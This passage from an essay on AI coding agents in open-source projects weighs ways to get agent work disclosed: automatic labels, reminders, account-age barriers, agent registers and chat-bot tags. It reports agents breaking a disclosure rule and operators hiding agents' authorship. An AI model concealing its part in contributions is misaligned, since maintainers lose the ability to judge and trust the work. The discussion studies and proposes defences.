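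Researchers could already measure part of this displacement. Declared agents leave a public record on GitHub, so anyone could check whether they send more pull requests to other projects after one turns them away. Such a study would miss undeclared agents, as most studies do.

### Making honesty cheaper

In the calculation, operators gain nothing by hiding an agent's work if maintainers accept declared work as readily as hidden work. Few projects would promise equal acceptance, but some offer a smaller incentive to disclose. Hora and Robbes found that Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computing, asks agents to identify themselves in the title of a pull request "for expedited processing". An operator could read this as meaning either faster acceptance or faster rejection.

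Automatic labels don't depend on rewarding operators for disclosure. Horikawa and colleagues urge the companies that build coding agents to record an agent's part in a change when it makes the change, since nobody can reliably recover that information later. Operators who want to hide the agent's part could still remove the label, but those who don't care would leave it on, and there are probably many of them.

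An automated reminder also worked well in the experiment with coding agents. Yang and colleagues sent a single message naming the disclosure rule to each agent that had broken it, and 55 to 97 percent of these agents, depending on the model, then added a truthful declaration. The weakest model often named the wrong company as its maker. If a code host asked everyone for a declaration, including human contributors, it could send such a message automatically whenever a pull request lacked one, without first working out who wrote the code.

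None of these measures deters an operator who is determined to hide. To do that, a platform has to make operators lose more when they are caught, as vouching and minimum account ages do. Judging by the table, a ban deters few operators when a throwaway account is enough to contribute, but even a 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter them when the account has taken years to build.

Some projects already treat new accounts with suspicion. Raskin and colleagues found 82 pull requests that maintainers had flagged or closed because of the author's profile, and 12 that a bot had flagged or closed for the same reason. The bot belongs to Transformers, a popular library of AI models, and its warning signs include a new GitHub account and an unusual number of copied projects within 24 hours. An eager student could trigger either. The study doesn't report how often the bot was wrong.

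The organisers of unitaryHACK, an annual event at which volunteers fix problems in quantum software, tried to reduce slop in 2026 by limiting each participant to four open pull requests at a time. According to Li and colleagues, 5 of the 10 maintainers who answered a survey afterwards reported more work than they had expected, compared with 4 of 14 the year before. The cap evidently didn't solve the problem, but the workload might have been worse without it, and too few maintainers responded to draw further conclusions.

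Barriers like these also keep out honest newcomers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), which draws partly on interviews with 11 maintainers, warns that projects are even closing programmes that brought in new contributors, such as easy first tasks.

### Registered agents and the privacy of everyone else

A register of agents would give each one a permanent identity linked to an operator others can contact. Wikipedia's approval system for bots is the longest-running example, and it requires only a username for the operator. Operators willing to register this way would give up little privacy, and Shambaugh would have had someone to complain to.

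The difficulty is with operators who don't register. A platform can recognise an unregistered agent with confidence only if it knows that the other accounts belong to people, which means checking everyone. Many volunteers contribute under a pseudonym, some of them because their employer or government would object to what they do. They would have to hand over identity documents, or some other proof, because of agents they have nothing to do with. The platform would also have to protect those records from thieves and from governments that wanted them.

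Even a voluntary register would need to confirm who each agent's operator is. An agent could invent its operator's name, as The Wikipedian points out. If a platform accepted that name without checking, a stranger could be blamed for something they knew nothing about. The operator would have to confirm the link from their own account.

Labelling the agent's messages is a more modest solution, since a label reveals nothing about the operator. Libera.Chat expects to introduce a "bot mode" that attaches a tag to every message from an account that turns it on. The staff favoured requiring it for bots that post text from language models, then began to discuss whether all bots should have it. One proposal was to strongly recommend the tag instead of requiring it, but some thought that would be impossible to enforce, and nobody liked a requirement that the staff would deliberately enforce weakly.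 They postponed the decision until January 2027.
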